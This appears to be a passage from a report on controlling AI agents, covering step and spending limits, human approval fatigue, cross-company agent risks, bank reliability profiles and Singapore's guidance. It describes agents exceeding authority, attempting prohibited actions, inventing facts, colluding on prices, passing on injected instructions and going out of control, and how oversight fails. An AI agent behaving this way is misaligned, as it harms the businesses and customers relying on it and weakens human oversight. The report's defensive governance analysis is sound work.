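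A step limit stops an agent after a set number of actions or model calls. Pan and colleagues found that teams usually choose this number by rule of thumb. A multi-agent system also needs a limit on handovers, because two agents could otherwise pass the same case back and forth indefinitely without either exceeding its own step limit.

Human approval works best as the last of several checks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The company sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Categories that are too broad cause the gate to stop harmless work, and ones that are too narrow are a burden to keep up to date.

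Logs let people find out what happened, though they don't prevent anything by themselves. Agents built with Microsoft's hosting libraries record traces by default. Logs matter more when agents work in teams, because users often can't see what each agent is doing. In *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said it was impossible to tell what the subagents were doing or what instructions they were using.

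Some of the controls Microsoft describes were still previews, which the company does not recommend for production. They included limits on outgoing network connections and points at which software can intervene in a tool call. Customers can rent sandboxes and identities from Microsoft, but they remain responsible for what agents may do in their business, such as a shop's rule about refunds.

### The refund desk with limits

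At the refund desk, the limits could look like this:

| Limit | Rule at the refund desk | What the shop can foresee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Only the paying agent can send money, and only to an account verified in the customer's name | Where money can go | Customers without a verified account wait for a person |
| Separate identities | Each agent has its own login | Which agent can take which step | Staff have to manage more logins |
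| Spending caps | $500 per refund and $25,000 a day | The largest possible loss | Valid claims wait once the desk reaches a cap |
| Steps and handovers | 20 tool calls per complaint, and no more than two returns to an earlier agent | The longest run, and where stuck cases end up | Some difficult but solvable cases stop early |
| Approval | A clerk approves refunds above $200 | Which payments get a second look | Customers wait for the clerk |
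| Log | Software records every call and payment | Nothing in advance, but an auditor can reconstruct the steps | Somebody has to read it, and it holds customer data |

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 complaints a day and pays 600 refunds averaging $30, or $18,000. With only the $500 limit, a faulty deciding agent that granted the maximum on every complaint could cost the shop $500,000 in a day. The daily cap would reduce this to $25,000. But if a bad batch of kettles raised valid claims to $30,000 one day, about 170 customers would have to wait until the next day or until a manager raised the cap.

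The approval threshold involves a similar trade-off. If 30 of the 600 refunds exceed $200 and a careful check takes four minutes, the clerk needs two hours a day to check them. Checking all 600 would take 40 hours, which is a full day's work for five people.

Even together, these limits would not make the agents' decisions correct or consistent. The deciding agent could refuse a valid claim on Monday and grant an identical one on Tuesday without breaking any rule. Apart from the clerk's approval, the limits mostly help the manager work out the worst harm the agents could do.

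### Whether people still check

An approval rule works only if the person approving pays attention to each request. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled an agent's requests for permission. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

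Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

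The testers had no code of their own at stake, and people may be more careful in their real jobs. Some of the decline could also have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest got through the most requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the test is much better evidence than the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, which Anthropic also cites. That rate could reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

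The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so adding the testers' review to the automated check would have made very little difference.

Automated checks can interrupt an agent's work by refusing actions. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these were mistaken. If the agent can't make progress after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who may have got out of the habit of checking, then has to decide the most difficult cases.

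Even an attentive person can judge only what an approval request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

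Asking people to write their own rules beforehand may not help. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents whose users had written such rules carried out 148 actions that went too far. The rules had told the agents to ask first, so the same people had to decide again at a busier moment, and they approved 133 of these actions.

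A more promising approach is to ask people for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84% by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, though that may just be because they have more reason to disagree with a plan.

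*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep approvers attentive, such as moving them between tasks and ensuring they do not benefit from what they approve. A shop should therefore not let a clerk approve refunds if the clerk's bonus depends on clearing the queue. It could also show the approver the order and the customer's photographs before the agent's recommendation.

The shop could test whether the clerk still checks claims by planting one false claim a day among the 30 real ones, with its payment disabled. If the clerk caught 45 out of 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. If the rate fell, the shop could raise the $200 threshold to give the clerk fewer cases to read, but more medium-sized refunds would then go through unchecked.

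## Two proposals for approving agents

The limits at the refund desk depend on the shop controlling all three agents. If a customer uses an AI assistant to write the complaint, the shop is dealing with a fourth agent, whose prompt it cannot read and whose permissions it cannot change. Two proposals from 2026 describe what an organisation should establish before it deploys an agent. One covers agents that deal with other organisations' agents, and the other covers the evidence a bank should hold on each agent it runs.

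### When the other agent belongs to someone else

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute wrote their framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is meant for policymakers, researchers and companies that deploy agents. The framework classifies systems by the rules that all their agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated system, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In an open environment, such as the public web, an agent may meet others with which it shares no rules.

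A company that runs all the agents can read their prompts, test them together and decide when to change them. If a supplier runs one of them, the company may not know which model that agent uses, what goal the supplier has set, or when either changes. The supplier also wants a higher price, so its agent may work against the company's even when both interpret each other's messages correctly. And once the supplier has acted on an order, the company can't undo it on its own.

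Reid and colleagues match each risk to controls, including these:

| Risk | How it arises | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood terms | Two agents use "delivery" or "authorised" in different senses | Shared definitions and a fixed message format |
| Unauthorised deals | An agent commits its company to more than it may | Human approval of large orders, confirmation of terms by both sides, a cooling-off period |
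| Leaked data | An agent passes on confidential information | Separate working memory for each counterpart, placeholders instead of real values |
| Malicious instructions | A message contains commands that one agent follows and passes on | Input filters, few permissions, joint attack tests |
| Bad-faith bargaining | An agent misstates its position or exploits a weakness in the other | Standards of conduct, reputation records, dispute procedures |
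| Collusion | Pricing agents settle on high prices | Monitoring of prices across the whole market |
| Untraceable failures | Each company's records stop at its own boundary | Shared identities and signed logs |

A company can introduce human approval on its own, but shared definitions require a contract, and price monitoring requires someone who can see the whole market. Companies also have little reason to look for collusion that profits them. Reid and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

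Less evidence exists about negotiations between two companies' agents, because few such negotiations happen. The closest example in the framework is Pactum, whose agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Much of the framework is therefore preparation for systems that companies have not built yet.

### An order for servers

In one of the framework's examples, a company wants to buy server hardware in an online marketplace and authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. The agent checks this limit once, before bargaining with the sellers' agents. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, the person responsible notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent doesn't check again and agrees to a deal above the new limit.

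If both agents had belonged to the company, it could have cancelled the order. But a seller may already be setting stock aside, so the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation just before it commits, and that the marketplace could offer a cooling-off period. Confirmation seems the better remedy because it stops the order before the seller acts on it. A cooling-off period helps if the person confirming also misses the mistake, but sellers have to hold stock for orders that may be cancelled.

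### What a reliability profile contains

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a financial institution uses. Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The proposal is a working draft, dated September 2026 and circulated for comment.

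A profile makes a limited claim, that an agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment $D$, the boundary is

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C),$$

where $T$ is the level of autonomy, $O$ the setting, $A^+$ and $A^-$ the permitted and prohibited actions, and $C$ the controls around the agent. One of the worked examples is an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering:

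| Part of the profile | Entry for the alert agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works through each alert, but an analyst approves the decision |
| Setting | Alerts about retail customers, for two listed patterns of transactions |
| Permitted actions | Read cases, query transactions, draft a report, recommend a decision |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file a report with the regulator, freeze an account, contact a customer |
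| Controls | Read-only access to customer data, the analyst's approval, a full record |
| Minimum results | No attempted prohibited actions and no invented facts in drafts, among others |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change |

The claim applies to one deployment, because the same product poses a different risk with read-only access than with a login that can change live data. Each entry also includes its source, such as a measurement, a configuration file or a manager's statement. If the bank's policy specifies read-only access but the login lets the agent change data, the profile has to record the conflict.

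The evidence for a profile can have three levels. At the lowest, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At the middle level, the bank also tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest among its four parts (autonomy, setting, actions and controls), so thorough tests of the controls can't make up for an untested claim about autonomy. The autonomy claim depends on what people do as well as on the settings. If the logs show that analysts approve everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous category.

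### Minimum results, set beforehand

Hsu and colleagues use much the same measures as Rabanser and colleagues, including consistency, robustness and rule compliance, but do not combine them into an overall score. Suppose the alert agent makes the right recommendation in 99% of cases and invents a fact in 1 draft out of 200. The average of the two results, 99.25%, looks excellent, yet an invented fact could end up in a report that accuses a customer of a crime. The profile therefore has "floors", or minimum results the agent must meet. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the other results are.

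The bank has to set the floors before the tests. Otherwise, it could see a result of 93% and decide that 90% was enough. The test plan must also fix the number of runs, which matters a great deal when the floor is zero. An agent that attempts a prohibited action in 0.1% of runs, independently each time, has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 runs but only a 37% chance of passing one of 1,000. Reports that an agent met the floor are therefore not comparable between banks unless they give the number of runs. Hsu and colleagues list the right number of runs as an open question.

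A profile includes a list of changes that cancel it or require a partial retest. Changes that would normally cancel the profile include moving the agent to a new setting, allowing it more consequential actions, removing a critical control, letting it delegate to other agents, or adopting a new model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. In one example, a vendor releases a new version of the model behind a payments agent. The bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and the committee that approved the agent can see the suspension the same day.

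### A bank buys card readers

Suppose a bank wants an agent to buy card readers for its branches by negotiating with a supplier's agent. The bank's agent may agree to orders of up to $50,000, which become binding when a bank employee confirms them. Reid and colleagues suggest controls but do not prescribe any, so the middle column of this table contains a reasonable selection.

| Before launch | Cross-company framework | Reliability profile |
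|---|---|---|
| Authority | Check the current spending limit at the moment of commitment | List prohibited actions and test that the controls on them work |
| Approval | An employee reviews each order | Logs show that the employee takes time and sometimes edits or rejects an order |
| Messages | Agree on definitions and a message format with the supplier | Include the channel between the agents in the tests |
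| Testing | Test both companies' agents together, or simulate suppliers | Repeat routine, borderline and hostile cases, and compare the results with the floors |
| After a failure | Use signed logs from both sides and an agreed dispute procedure | Keep a full record of the bank's agent |

The two proposals also affect each other. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, but a binding purchase order doesn't clearly belong to any of them. It resembles their example of a trade with a cancellation window if the bank can cancel within a day, but is closer to an irreversible payment if it can't. A cooling-off clause in the contract could therefore put the agent in a lower-risk class.

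Neither proposal would reliably catch a supplier's agent that learns how the bank's agent bargains. Suppose the bank's agent always accepts the third offer. The supplier's agent might discover this over several deals and hold its price at $230 per reader instead of dropping to $210. An order of 200 readers would then cost $46,000 instead of $42,000. The order would still be within the limit, both agents would agree on the terms, and the employee would see nothing unusual. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of exploitation, but standards of conduct are hard to enforce against an agent that merely bargains well. Simulated suppliers would reveal the weakness only if the testers had designed them to look for it. The bank would be more likely to notice if it regularly compared its prices with quotes from other suppliers.

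Both agents could also make the same mistake. If each reads "100 units" as 100 readers when the catalogue lists them in boxes of five, their confirmations will match and miss the error, because confirming the terms reveals only disagreements. The risk is greater if the two companies use the same model, and the bank can't choose which model the supplier uses.

### Singapore's voluntary guidance

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and updated it in May. It covers limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. An organisation first weighs how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. A contract or sale counts as hard to reverse because it can create further obligations, so the card-reader agent would be a natural case for human approval.

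IMDA also advises organisations to test agents before launch, introduce them gradually, monitor them afterwards, and define which changes trigger a review. If the person who approves actions can't be reached, the system should refuse by default. IMDA warns that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when they involve agents from different organisations, especially without access to the other system's internals. Reid and colleagues add more detail on who can apply each control.

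One of the guidance's case studies describes a simpler way to approve agents. Dayos, an automation company, rated every type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Sorting tasks this way takes much less work than a full profile, but it gives an outsider less evidence that the agent stays within its limits.

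Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In July 2026, Singapore's central bank published a separate proposal, under which software checks an agent's authority and proposed action before the agent acts. Such a check would suit the server order well, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the proposal is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. In the United States, federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Hsu and colleagues hope that profiles will help fill this gap.

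### Groups, updates and strict floors

Both proposals accept an objection to approving agents one by one, which is that tests of single agents may not predict how a group behaves. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they can do something that none of them can do alone, so the bank has to profile and test the combined system.

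That is feasible when the bank owns all three agents. It is much harder with outside agents, even if their owners cooperate. If the bank negotiates with three suppliers at once and each supplier's agent has four versions, there are $4^3 = 64$ combinations, and testing each one 50 times would take 3,200 runs. Reid and colleagues admit that current tests use simplified simulations and leave a wide gap between testing and real use. They propose joint testing in a shared environment, but the methods are still at an early stage.

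Another objection is that a profile may expire soon after the bank finishes it. Both worked examples are valid for a month at most, so a week of testing would take up about a quarter of that time. Expiry is still useful because a new model can behave very differently in an existing system, as Cursor found when its agent team went out of control with GPT-5.6 Sol. Hsu and colleagues suggest partial retests for smaller changes and cheap, largely automatic profiles for low-risk agents. Many agents could also share one profile for the platform they run on. That would save work, but if the platform's profile became invalid, so would every profile that relied on it. BNY, a US bank, has 20,000 employees building agents on a single platform. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this concentration of risk, and they have not yet decided which changes need a full retest.

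Strict floors may also exclude useful agents. The alert agent would fail if it tried to close a case, even if its login made that impossible. One reason to count blocked attempts is that somebody might later give the agent a login that allows more actions. But a ban on invented facts could exclude an agent that makes fewer such errors than the analysts who now write the reports. Hsu and colleagues do not address that comparison, but they do allow an institution to use an agent that has no profile if the institution documents that it accepts a high risk.

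Reid and colleagues see a similar problem in existing approval procedures. Many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that they can't list in advance. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list everything it might do, which leaves it with mostly narrow, procedural tasks. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve an agent's plans one at a time, or let the agent build up a record as an apprentice does. The card-reader agent could start with orders of up to $1,000 and earn a higher limit. But unlike an apprentice, it couldn't be held responsible for a bad order, so the bank would still have to name an employee who could be.
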